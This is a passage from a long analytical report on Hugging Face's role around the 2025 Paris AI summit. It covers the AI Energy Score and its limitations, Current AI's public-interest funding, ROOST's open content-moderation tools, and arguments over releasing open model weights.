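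The Sustainable AI Coalition's *A Standardized Approach to Evaluating AI Model Energy Efficiency* probably describes the roles most accurately. It names Hugging Face and Salesforce as joint leaders and Cohere and Carnegie Mellon as partners. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov led the work, and Hugging Face hosted the code, the data and the leaderboard. Meta's contribution is unclear, apart from Wu's early membership. The government and the Peace Forum named Meta as a collaborator, but Salesforce and the coalition left it out.

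### Where the stars can mislead

Star ratings are much easier to misread for AI models than for fridges, which all do much the same job and run all day. AI models do many different jobs, and some handle a thousand times as many requests as others.

The AI Energy Score rates models only against others in the same size class, so a model with more stars can use more energy than one with fewer. Salesforce's release displayed the five-star label for TextBase-70B, a large text model that used 1,722 watt-hours per 1,000 requests. That is about 90 times as much as the 19 watt-hours used for the same requests by xLAM-7b-r, a Salesforce text model in a different class that has two stars. TextBase-70B looks efficient mainly in comparison with Cohere's Command R+, which used 3,426 watt-hours and has one star. The documentation explains that ratings apply within a class, but a customer who sees only the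 label could easily miss this.

Stars are also unreliable for comparing energy use across tasks. The most efficient image generator on the leaderboard has five stars and uses 187 watt-hours per 1,000 pictures, while the least efficient text classifier has one star and uses 28 watt-hours. The stars therefore don't help someone decide whether to illustrate a web page at all. Hugging Face intends them only for choosing between models for a given task, and prints the watt-hours on the label for other comparisons.

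A more efficient model can still raise total energy use if people use it more, which economists call a rebound effect. Suppose a company replaces the large Whisper with the small one and, because each recording now takes so little energy, transcribes every customer call instead of one in ten. Energy per recording falls by 84%, but the number of recordings rises tenfold. If the company used to transcribe a million calls a day, its daily GPU energy rises from 87 to 134 kilowatt-hours. The saving disappears once use has grown about 6.4 times. The AI Energy Score documentation partly addresses this by telling users to multiply the energy figure by the number of requests. It also suggests that governments could set a minimum rating for models that have many users or run around the clock, which would make popular models more efficient without limiting how much people use them.

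A larger model can also save energy if it needs fewer attempts. Phi-4 has one star and uses 28.74 watt-hours per 1,000 requests. SmolLM-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face, has four stars and uses 7.64. Suppose a user can recognise a wrong answer and tries again until the answer is right. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the energy for 1,000 correct answers is the listed figure divided by *p*. If Phi-4 is right 90% of the time, it needs about 32 watt-hours. SmolLM uses less energy only if it is right at least 24% of the time. It probably would be on easy questions, but it could fall well short on hard ones, and the user would also have wasted time checking wrong answers.

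The makers reply that users should consider accuracy and speed alongside energy. This is sensible, but the leaderboard doesn't list accuracy, so users have to look for it elsewhere. The Frugal AI Challenge could score both accuracy and energy because each of its tasks had known right answers. Open-ended text generation has none, so any measure of its quality would be open to dispute.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the AI Energy Score tests one request at a time, while commercial services process requests in batches whenever they can. To produce each piece of an answer, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory. If it is answering 30 people at once, it can read them once for all 30, which cuts the energy per answer.

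The leaderboard suggests that this distorts the results. Hugging Face's SmolLM comes in three sizes, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which used 7.28, 8.10 and 7.64 watt-hours respectively. The largest has more than twelve times as many parameters as the smallest but used only 5% more energy, and less than the middle one. The most likely explanation is that such small models leave most of an H100 idle, so the test mainly measures the energy needed to keep the chip switched on. In a busy service, the smallest model would probably use far less energy than the others. The test may therefore get the order of some models wrong, as well as the amounts of energy they use.

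Energy figures from companies support this. Google estimated that the median text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, according to *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of about 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT request. On the leaderboard, Meta's Llama 3 70B used 1.72 watt-hours per request for the GPU alone. The requests differed, so the exact ratio is not a reliable comparison. Still, a test that runs one request at a time can easily give a figure several times too high for a busy service, and the error would grow in proportion if that figure were scaled up to a billion users.

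The project's leaders knew about this. They fixed the batch size at one to test every model under identical conditions. In *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!*, an August 2025 post about OpenAI's new open-weight models, Hugging Face acknowledged that batching could improve efficiency further and promised more research on it. The company also declined to accept Altman's figure until OpenAI disclosed more about how it arrived at the number.

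### Reasoning models

Hugging Face planned to release the leaderboard's next version in September 2025 but released it in December. It added a task for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The team ran 40 open models on the same hardware, with 1,000 prompts on topics from sports trivia to mathematics. Metz and Bass report that models used, on average, 30 times as much energy with reasoning as without it. The first version of the same story, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), put the average at 100 times.

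An average is not very informative here, because the models differ so much:

| Model | Reasoning off (Wh per 1,000 prompts) | Reasoning on (Wh per 1,000 prompts) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 18 | 12,791 | about 700 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18 | 9,462 | about 510 |
| DeepSeek R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 50 | 7,627 | about 150 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12 | 547 | about 46 |
| gpt-oss-120b (low and high settings) | 5,313 | 8,504 | 1.6 |

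The energy use of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looks steady only because its low setting already includes some reasoning. The other models' ratios are large mainly because reasoning makes a model write much more text. Choosing a small model therefore doesn't always save energy. With reasoning switched on, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, used more energy than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion. SmolLM3 has five stars for ordinary text generation but one for reasoning, so changing a setting can turn it from one of the most efficient choices into one of the least efficient. Luccioni gave more careful advice when she told Metz and Bass that "choosing the right model for the right task is important".

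One of the December figures casts some doubt on the February ones. The DeepSeek model in the table is a retrained version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and it used 50 watt-hours without reasoning. The February figure for Llama 3 70B, which is the same size and has nearly the same design, is 1,720 watt-hours. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain a 34-fold gap. The length of the answers, the software or the way the team spread the model over several chips may have changed between the two rounds. Hugging Face maintains that energy use stays the same as long as the hardware, model and task do, but comparing results for the largest models across the two dates would be unwise.

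### Who took part, and who runs it now

Salesforce promised at the launch to be the first developer to disclose energy data for its closed models, and it did submit results. The largest closed developers have not done the same. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft appear on the December leaderboard only through open-weight models, which the project could test without their help. In September 2026, Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still published no figures that would let customers compare their models. Google and OpenAI have given figures for a typical request, but these cover a whole service, so they don't help a customer choose between a company's large and small models.

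The score therefore had little influence on the companies at the centre of the frontier safety debate. Most of them did not volunteer their models' energy use, even though this information is fairly harmless. That is a discouraging sign for voluntary disclosure of more sensitive information, such as the results of tests for weapons knowledge. Energy ratings would not have revealed such dangers themselves.

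Luccioni has since left Hugging Face, and Gamazaychikov has left Salesforce. Goldman reported in May 2026 that they had founded the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm (*The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, 2026). They plan to keep developing the AI Energy Score, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*. The leaderboard is still on Hugging Face. It was originally meant to be updated every six months, but its latest listed results date from December 2025.

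Their newer project, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), addresses two of the score's main weaknesses, the absence of closed models and the unrealistic batch size. The Sustainable AI Group released it on 29 September 2026. The team first measured more than 20 open models under realistic conditions, varying the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests over about 2,400 test runs. For each closed model that runs on GPUs, it finds the open models with the most similar observed performance and uses their measured power to estimate a range for the closed one. Gemini needs a separate calculation based on Google's own disclosure, because outsiders cannot meter Google's chips.

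By these estimates, one model can use more than thirty times as much energy as another for the same task. The companies' most capable models used nearly four times as much as their lightweight ones. A typical session with an AI agent, which carries out a long series of steps by itself, used 27 times as much as a typical chat. Price was a mediocre guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about one comparison in five.

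A closed model with an unusual design could fall outside its estimated range. CLEER's public comparisons also use the same number of tokens for every model, so they leave out differences in how much each model writes. Those differences were the main cause of the large gaps in the reasoning tests. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap that developers who think the numbers are wrong can "prove it with some actual data".

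The AI Energy Score competes with the older ML.ENERGY leaderboard, run by researchers at the University of Michigan. The leaderboard's third version, described in ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026), covers reasoning models and tests them on Nvidia's newer B200 chip as well as the H100. Companies can use the same software to test private models on their own machines, according to the University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026), but the researchers cannot use it to measure requests to a closed commercial service.

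So far, governments have done more to publicize the rating than to require it. Its makers drafted model contract clauses that would require suppliers to provide a score, and hoped lawmakers would begin with voluntary disclosure and later make it compulsory. The OECD lists the *AI Energy Score* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but this is modest recognition, as the OECD says it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. Nobody has yet submitted an example of the score in use to the catalogue.

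Nvidia, which makes the only chip used for official ratings, will own the leaderboard if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face. It would have no obvious reason to favour particular models, but it would have less reason to add rival chips to the test. Without those chips, the score cannot show whether a model would use less energy on other hardware.

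## Public-interest AI and the Current AI letter

Hugging Face did less on the summit's public-interest theme than on energy, and mostly supported other people's plans. Delangue spoke on a panel, signed an open letter and endorsed Current AI on the company's behalf. Current AI is a partnership that launched on 11 February to fund public-interest AI.

### What "public interest" meant at the summit

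Public-interest AI means data, tools and models built as shared resources for social benefit. The fullest official statement of the idea is *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), which ten governments endorsed on the summit's last day. The governments accepted that the public interest differs from place to place, and set conditions instead of a one-line definition. The public must have a chance to take part, the results must serve equity, and nobody should use AI where it is incompatible with international human rights law. The governments also wanted open public goods, enforced accountability, environmental sustainability and an alternative to markets that a few companies dominate.

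The governments thought that the main obstacle for newcomers to AI was access to good data, rather than the shortage of computing power that many people assume. They also favoured smaller models for particular local needs, which require less data and less power. The wildfire detector in the Frugal AI Challenge is close to what they had in mind.

"Open-source AI" describes how a developer releases a system, not what people do with it. "State-owned AI" describes who owns the system, which doesn't determine whom it serves, since a ministry can use its own model against the people who paid for it and a charity can build one that serves them. "AI for good" usually means applying AI to a worthy goal, such as the United Nations' development goals, whoever controls the system or profits from it. One model can fit several of these descriptions. Apertus, for example, is a language model from Swiss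 public institutions, which released its data and training method as well as its weights, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, is one of those institutions.

Abeba Birhane, a researcher who spoke on a public-interest panel at the summit, doubts that "public-interest AI" usually means much more than "AI for good". In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, she describes three overlapping versions: helping universities and charities build their own systems, using AI to solve social problems, and making existing systems less biased. She objects that all three give the public more AI but no more power. The Charter's conditions on participation and accountability partly address this objection, at least on paper.

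Suppose a public hospital buys a closed model that spots early tumours on scans. It works well and patients pay nothing, so it is AI for good. Whether it is also public-interest AI depends largely on the contract. If independent auditors can test the model, patients have a say in how the hospital uses it, and clinics in poorer districts get it too, the arrangement meets the conditions on accountability, participation and equity. It still fails on openness and leaves the hospital dependent on one supplier. If the supplier keeps the scans to train its next product, Birhane's warning about health data also applies, because the company may gain a great deal and the public very little. The Charter treats openness as a principle but not an entry requirement, so the most sensible reading is that this is a public-interest use of a model that is not a public good.

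A police force could download an open-source face-recognition model and use it to identify people at a peaceful protest. The model may pass every test of openness and be small and cheap to run, but this use is not in the public interest because it violates the protesters' rights. A rescue team could use the same model to find a missing child, so "public-interest" has to describe the whole arrangement, including who uses the model and for what, while "open source" describes only the release. The police example also shows a weakness in the Charter, because a developer who has published a model cannot stop the police from using it. The governments relied on existing national and international law to prevent such uses.

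Frontier safety fits within the idea of public interest. *Toward public interest AI* (Gimpel, 2024), an article for the Digital Public Goods Alliance, described public-interest AI as systems that serve humankind's "long-term survival and well-being". A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon fails that test. The governments' promise in the Charter to prevent "individual and collective harms, risks, threats and violations" is broad enough to cover this case too, but none of the Charter's principles deals with dangerous abilities, thresholds for severe risk or decisions to withhold a model.

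### How Current AI began

Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public-interest AI, founded Current AI, the main new institution under that theme. Vilas Dhar, who appeared on Delangue's panel, came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of Current AI's funders.

The Current AI partnership began with $400 million. *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the MacArthur Foundation's copy of the launch press release, lists seven core partners: the French government, AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations. According to Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026), France contributed €100 million, about a quarter of the total. PR Newswire's version of the release calls the $400 million "initial" and gives a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

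Current AI's founders planned to spend the money on data, especially local datasets in health, education and the media. They also wanted to pay for open standards and tools, and for ways to audit AI systems and measure their social and environmental effects. The release mentions security and "trust and safety", but not tests of frontier models.

The two versions of the release disagree about how many governments backed the partnership, and the summit's own documents don't match either:

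| Document | Governments | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation, text of the release | 8 | Not named | Not named |
| MacArthur Foundation, list of country partners | 9 | No | Yes |
| PR Newswire | 10 | Not named | Not named |
| Paris Charter | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Summit's closing statement | 9 | Yes | No |

The best count is ten countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. All ten endorsed the Charter, which included a promise to support a global initiative for public-interest AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* lists the same ten. The figure of eight probably leaves out India, which is missing from the MacArthur Foundation's list, and France, which that list also counts as a core partner.

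Governments could back the partnership without funding it. France is the only government among the core partners, although the release also credits "other leading governments" with investing, without naming them or giving sums. In the Charter, the ten governments promised to identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives by 30 June 2025. Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes free copyright licences and took part in the summit, argued in *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* that the Charter had the right words but too few endorsements and too little about how to carry them out.

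Hugging Face is one of five "supporters" in the MacArthur Foundation's list, and Delangue is one of eleven "champions". Both categories are separate from the core partners, and the list gives no financial contribution for either. The letter expressed support for Current AI, but nothing in the launch documents indicates that Hugging Face founded or funded the organisation.

### The letter Delangue signed

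The champions were the signatories of an open letter. Kahn (2025) covered the letter in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. Besides Delangue and Hoffman, the signatories included Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board. The letter had ten signatories at first and eleven by the time Current AI launched.

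The signatories asked governments, companies and civil society to help create "new global public goods in AI". This meant public access to "high-value data sets", with privacy protections. Kahn inferred that some of the data would be biological or medical, because the signatories hoped for breakthroughs against diseases such as cancer. They also wanted incentives for smaller, open models that use less energy, and more research into how AI helps and harms people in schools, healthcare and home care.

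These requests suited Hugging Face well, since they would bring more datasets and small open models to the Hub. Several other signatories also ran AI companies that stood to gain from free data. That doesn't make the requests bad, but the letter is weak evidence of what Delangue would support against his company's interests.

Kahn reports no request about weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. He would probably have mentioned one, since he explains that severe risks had dominated the two earlier summits. Safety comes up in two general phrases: the signatories wanted "safe" access to data and safer open-source AI.

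People who write in support of a fund for datasets and small models have no particular duty to discuss extinction, and small models are less likely than the largest ones to have dangerous abilities. The letter's silence about such risks matters more for biological data. Tumour records mainly raise privacy questions, but data on what makes a virus spread more easily could help someone train a model that gives novices expert knowledge. A fund that pays for open biological data needs a specific rule about which data to leave out, not just a general wish for safe access.

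### Can public AI work in a concentrated market?

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, attended the summit as delegates. In a statement that week, they supported France's effort to build an open, decentralised alternative through the public-interest programme, but expected it to fail without "an equally robust commitment to highlighting the major distortions" in the AI market. They argued that a few firms control the infrastructure and the routes to customers, and so are best placed to capture the value that others create.

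Suppose Current AI pays for a large, free collection of recorded speech in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and its neighbours. A start-up in Lagos can train a voice assistant on it, but so can Google, which already has the computers, the phones and the users. The start-up may have to rent computing power from one large company and reach its customers through another's app store. Hausa speakers benefit from a better assistant in either case, but most of the profit may still go to a company that didn't need the help, leaving the market about as concentrated as before.

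The supporters responded by building an alternative. Macron said in the launch release that Current AI would help diversify the market by giving many partners access to data and computing power. The governments behind the Charter named market concentration as a problem, and the summit's closing statement made avoiding it a priority. The argument has some merit, since a free dataset lowers the cost of entry, and a decent free service can put pressure on companies' prices and terms even if few people use it.

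The answer is incomplete, though, because it doesn't address the advantages that large companies already have. The Charter contains no new competition rules, and two of Current AI's core partners, Google and Salesforce, are large technology companies. The funding was also small for the task. France's €100 million was less than a thousandth of the €109 billion in AI investment that Macron had announced two days earlier. Creative Commons argued that philanthropy could not pay for something as widely used as public infrastructure, and it wanted governments to invest in computing, training and openly licensed data.

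Delangue had long shared AI Now's worry about concentrated power, but the requests Kahn reports would create new resources without restraining the companies that dominate the market. Such resources may not prevent concentration. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, people could keep publishing free models on the Hub while one company gained more control over how others find and obtain them.

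Kak and Myers West also complained that the summit too often presented AI as a tool for sustainability when AI was itself straining the climate. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score is a partial exception because it measures that strain directly. But it does not limit the strain, and Kak and Myers West wanted governments to keep the building of AI infrastructure within what the planet can sustain.

### What Current AI has funded and built

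Current AI showed its first product at the next summit, in India, a year after the launch. It was a prototype handheld device that ran AI without an internet connection and supported more than 22 languages, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*. Current AI developed it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, and demonstrated it on 20 February 2026. The invitation to the event, Current AI and Kalpa Impact's *Making AI for everyone*, called it a "debut collaborative build". A device like this could help people with poor connections whose languages commercial systems handle badly. It also keeps their data from going to a company.

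The second product was Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot that Current AI and its partners built in seven weeks on top of Apertus. It shows users how much time and energy they have used, displays the tools it is using, and lets them delete all their data with one click. It doesn't present itself as a person or try to keep users talking. EPFL describes it as the first milestone in a 12-month effort to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts.

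Hugging Face was one of the ten organisations that built Alpha Chat, Stanciuc reports. This is the clearest sign that its support for Current AI went beyond signing the letter, though its share of the work was probably modest, given the number of organisations and the seven-week timeframe. Alpha Chat's energy display resembles the company's work for the Paris summit, but EPFL does not credit individual features to particular contributors.

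By July 2026, seventeen months after its launch, Current AI had made $3.2 million in grants, less than 1% of the money committed. That figure understates its activity because it excludes spending on its own products and staff, but it is a slow start for an organisation that set out to reshape the field. Commitments had barely grown, to just over $400 million, or about 16% of the five-year target with 28% of the time gone. Current AI had also made a deal with Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose chief operating officer had signed the 2025 letter.

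Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, wants to create a "public option" for AI. She compares it to the World Wide Web, which is free and available to anyone. The comparison is apt, but her critics can use it too, because a handful of companies built enormous, dominant businesses on the free web.

The frontier-safety risks of Current AI's own products look small so far. According to EPFL, Current AI chose Apertus for its openness, governance, languages and traceable data. A prototype chatbot built on such a model is unlikely to give a novice much help with a weapon. The risks would grow if a public alternative matched the best private models and its makers published everything, as Apertus's did, because anyone could then run a model with the most dangerous abilities of the day on their own computer.

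## Openness as a route to safety: ROOST and the case behind it

Hugging Face's main safety contribution to the summit was its support for ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched in Paris on 10 February 2025 to build free safety software. Hugging Face staff and others had been arguing since 2023 that openness makes AI safer, and ROOST grew out of that argument.

### From an open letter to an official summit event

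Columbia University and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, coordinated an open letter in October 2023, as governments prepared to meet at Bletchley Park. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually collected 1,821 signatures, conceded that criminals can abuse open models and that unprepared developers can deploy them badly. But it argued that proprietary technology has the same problems, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and said it was "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm.

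The letter is more cautious than that slogan. Its signatories rejected the view that closed control is the *only* way to prevent harm, but someone could agree with them and still think it is the right precaution for a few dangerous models. The signatories also said they disagreed with one another about how developers should release open-source AI, so signing did not commit anyone to publishing every model.

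Julien Chaumond, a Hugging Face co-founder, and Yacine Jernite signed the letter. So did Anne Bouverot, later Macron's envoy for the Paris summit; Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister; and Bruno Sportisse of Inria. Some of the people who would shape French policy on the summit therefore agreed with Hugging Face about openness more than a year before it.

Columbia and Mozilla followed the letter with two expert meetings. The first, in February 2024, worked out what "open" should mean for AI. The second, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, brought more than 45 people to San Francisco on 19 November 2024, including Rob Reich, then a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, the French government co-sponsored it as an official event before the summit, and France's AI minister gave the closing remarks.

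Jernite belonged to the working group of twelve that spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. He also co-wrote the proceedings with people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, the AI Now Institute and other organisations. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, set out five research priorities:

- how the public and affected communities can help to shape safety tools
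- better content classifiers, the programs that label text, images or sound as harmful
- a map of the free safety tools available to developers, and of the gaps between them
- the risks of AI agents
- harms that governments' and companies' definitions of safety leave out, such as those from military use

François and colleagues focused mainly on accidents and deliberate misuse by people with little skill, rather than on frontier safety, and set aside attacks by skilled adversaries. That scope still includes a novice who wants to build a weapon, and their list of harmful content includes "indiscriminate weapons". But most of the tools they catalogued for such content are filters and tests, which protect a service only while its operator keeps using them. One exception is Tampering Attack Resistance, a method of building safeguards into open-weight models that users cannot easily train away.

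The organisers claimed less influence on the summit after it than they had promised beforehand. The day before the Convening, François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) promised in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* that its results would "directly shape the agenda and actions for the Summit". In the proceedings, updated after the summit, the organisers claimed only that the research agenda "informed relevant parts" of the summit, without naming them. ROOST is the best evidence for the weaker claim. Columbia incubated it, its programme matches the gaps in tools that the Convening identified, and its founders launched it at the summit.

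### ROOST's purpose, money and partners

Any website that lets people post has to find illegal or abusive material, decide what to do about it and sometimes report it to the authorities. Large platforms build their own software for this, and smaller ones buy it or go without. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' sites for abuse, and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). One of those customers, the chat service Discord, had to build a replacement from scratch. Safety engineers told ROOST's founders that they kept rebuilding the same tools each time they changed employer.

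ROOST set out to build a common set. It began with three kinds of software:

- tools to find, remove and report child sexual abuse material
- classifiers for other harms, beginning with a model from the games company Roblox that detects abuse in recorded speech
- consoles on which human moderators review posts, with features to protect them from the strain of the work

ROOST does not write content rules, so each platform still has to decide what to forbid. Child safety was a sensible first focus because child sexual abuse material is illegal in many countries, so there is less to argue about than there is with hate speech or misinformation.

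Platformer put ROOST's initial funding at $27 million. Camille François, the Columbia professor who became its founding president, said it was $28 million in her launch letter. The two figures are compatible, since Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported "more than $27 million".

In *Launching ROOST*, François divided the organisation's supporters into two groups. The founding partners, "without whom this organization could not have hatched", were Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, together with AI Collaborative, the Knight Foundation, the McGovern Foundation, the Project Liberty Institute and the organisations of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Hugging Face was in the larger group, the launch partners, with Mozilla, Microsoft, Wikimedia, the social network Bluesky and others. She did not say how much any partner gave.

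A post Jernite co-wrote in December 2025 described Hugging Face as "one of ROOST's founding members". The launch letter is better evidence, because François wrote it at the time and deliberately distinguished the two groups. On launch day, Jernite wrote only that the company would "serve as a partner".

ROOST also had a backer among the summit's organisers in Martin Tisné, the envoy for public-interest AI and founder of Current AI, who ran AI Collaborative. François thanked Macron and his team for making ROOST "a key outcome" of the summit. Meta, Reddit and Snap, which run some of the largest social platforms, did not join ROOST.

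### What ROOST had released by late 2026

ROOST's two main programs, Osprey and Coop, handle different stages of content moderation. If 300 new accounts on a social network post the same link within a minute, Osprey spots the pattern by applying the network's rules to the stream of activity, and can block the accounts automatically. If a post needs human judgement, Coop sends it to a suitable moderator, along with relevant background information, and records the decision. Coop can also file a report with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports.

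Osprey, which came from Discord, processes more than 50 million events a day at Bluesky and other organisations, according to ROOST. Coop reached its first full release in June 2026. One Coop user, which ROOST does not name, estimated that the program had cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. Kyodo, a small messaging platform, reported catching threats that it had previously missed. ROOST published these accounts from its own users, but they describe the kind of organisation it had promised to help. When ROOST announced the release in *Coop 1.0*, the two programs did not yet exchange data, so a moderator working in Coop could not see what Osprey had flagged.

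In October 2025 OpenAI and ROOST released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that takes a platform's written rules along with a post and returns a decision and its reasoning. A forum for cancer patients could allow frank talk about death that a children's game would forbid, and neither would need to train a new classifier. Hugging Face hosts the weights, and Giada Pistilli, its principal ethicist, was on the panel that announced the model at the Paris Peace Forum.

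Hugging Face and ROOST also launched the ROOST Model Community, which connects people who build safety classifiers with people who use them. Mistral, Roblox and several smaller companies have since contributed models. On 8 December 2025 the two organisations and OpenAI held a hackathon in San Francisco for 75 people. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, lists some of the projects, including an assistant for handling users' appeals and a test of how well the models worked when the policy or the post was not in English, particularly in humanitarian aid. OpenAI offered up to $50,000 in credits for its services.

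The hackathon's organisers reported that gpt-oss-safeguard had passed 40,000 downloads a month. A much simpler classifier that detects sexual images had 90.5 million, which made it the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face. There is demand for free safety models, but most of it so far is for a simple program that does one narrow job.

By late 2026 ROOST had delivered working software in its chosen field, and Hugging Face had helped as host, organiser and adviser. None of these releases tests whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon or can escape human control. A company could write a policy against weapons questions and use gpt-oss-safeguard to enforce it, but only on a service it runs itself.

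### Jernite's case, premise by premise

Jernite gave the fullest statement of Hugging Face's reasoning on the day ROOST launched. The argument of Jernite, in *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety measures depend on tools that people can actually use.
2. Closed tools shut out small developers.
3. Closed tools hide the value choices that their makers have built into them.
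4. Open tools let outsiders examine and improve them.
5. Openness therefore improves safety.

The first premise is sound, and people who debate AI policy often neglect it. François and colleagues found no open benchmark for checking a model specifically for child safety, so even a well-intentioned small developer had no standard way to do it. The premise also holds for frontier safety, since a rule requiring companies to test for weapons knowledge is only as good as the tests. Some of those tools are already open, including Inspect, the model evaluation software that Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) publishes free of charge. But tools are not enough by themselves, because a developer whose test reveals a dangerous ability still has to decide to hold the model back, and may have strong commercial reasons not to.

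Smyte's customers are good evidence for the second premise, as is the unnamed company that says it saved 95%. Jernite blamed the exclusion partly on companies that treat safety tools as "a guarded competitive advantage", but some restrictions would remain even if every company became more generous. Developers cannot freely share collections of child abuse images for training classifiers, because possessing the images is a crime. Microsoft also requires developers to ask for permission to use PhotoDNA, which recognises known abuse images.

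Free software also costs money to run. In *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, Khan (2025) warned that small developers and charities might lack the staff to adapt ROOST's tools, and proposed training, grants or technical support. Coop's makers rewrote its instructions and simplified its installation for the first full release, which suggests that early users had found it difficult.

The third premise is about power. Jernite argued that when large companies alone decide how to balance safety against other aims, they repeatedly put the needs of marginalised people last. A classifier contains such decisions. If its makers trained it to treat one community's slang as abuse, members of that community will lose posts without knowing why. Letting each platform supply its own policy is an improvement because the rules are then written down where people can dispute them.

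Publishing a model's weights reveals less about its makers' choices, because nobody can read a model's values from several billion numbers. One team at the hackathon had to test for them by giving gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without a policy and seeing which ones it called "good". Open weights made the experiment easier, but the team could have run much the same test through a paid service. A company could also publish its content policy while keeping the model closed.

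The case for many different standards is stronger for content moderation than for weapons. If a forum has lax rules about insults, the damage mostly stays on that forum, and its users can leave. But lax rules about biological weapons at a single developer put everyone at risk, however careful the other developers are, so variety in these rules makes the world less safe.

Support for the fourth premise comes mainly from cybersecurity. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most companies wrote their own security software. Free programs such as OpenSSL, which encrypts data sent between computers, then gave them a shared alternative. Attackers could read the code, but so could thousands of defenders, who found and fixed flaws. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which described a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more than attackers.

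Openness does not automatically bring scrutiny, though. Khan cites Log4j, a free program maintained by a handful of people, which companies had built into a vast number of products before anyone noticed a severe flaw in it. Scrutiny has also been slow in ROOST's own field, where the organisation announced independent research into how accurately existing tools detect child abuse material only on 10 November 2026. Someone has to pay for that kind of examination, whether or not the code is public. An open classifier also carries a risk that an open encryption program does not, because an abuser can test altered images on a private copy until one gets through. An abuser can probe a closed classifier too, but its operator may notice the attempts.

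With these qualifications, the four premises make a good case for open safety *tools*. The conclusion is a problem because "openness" there can also mean publishing the AI models that the tools are supposed to make safe. A closed laboratory can use open tools, and OpenAI helped found ROOST while keeping its best models private. Someone could therefore accept everything Jernite wrote about tools and still oppose releasing a particular model's weights.

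The comparison with cybersecurity fails at the same point. People who use encryption software install fixes because they want to be protected, but if researchers find that an open-weight model will help design a weapon, someone who wants that help has no reason to install a safer version. Finding the flaw helps the public only if someone can then fix it in the copies people would misuse.

The issue of Platformer that welcomed ROOST also linked to a *Wall Street Journal* report in which AI safety experts said that the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was more likely than its American rivals to give instructions for dangerous things. This is awkward for the case that openness leads to safety, because openness had not made DeepSeek's model safe. It does not show that open models are always less safe, since a careless closed developer could have trained the same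 model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". A licence may forbid military or criminal use, but its author has little power to enforce it.

ROOST treats the permanence of an open release as a virtue. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, it promised that gpt-oss-safeguard would be a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". After what happened to Smyte's customers, this promise is valuable, because users can keep a helpful tool even if its supplier changes its mind. But permanence also lets people keep using a dangerous model after its developer regrets releasing it. Whether permanence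 is good or bad depends on what the developer releases, so a general preference for openness cannot settle the question.

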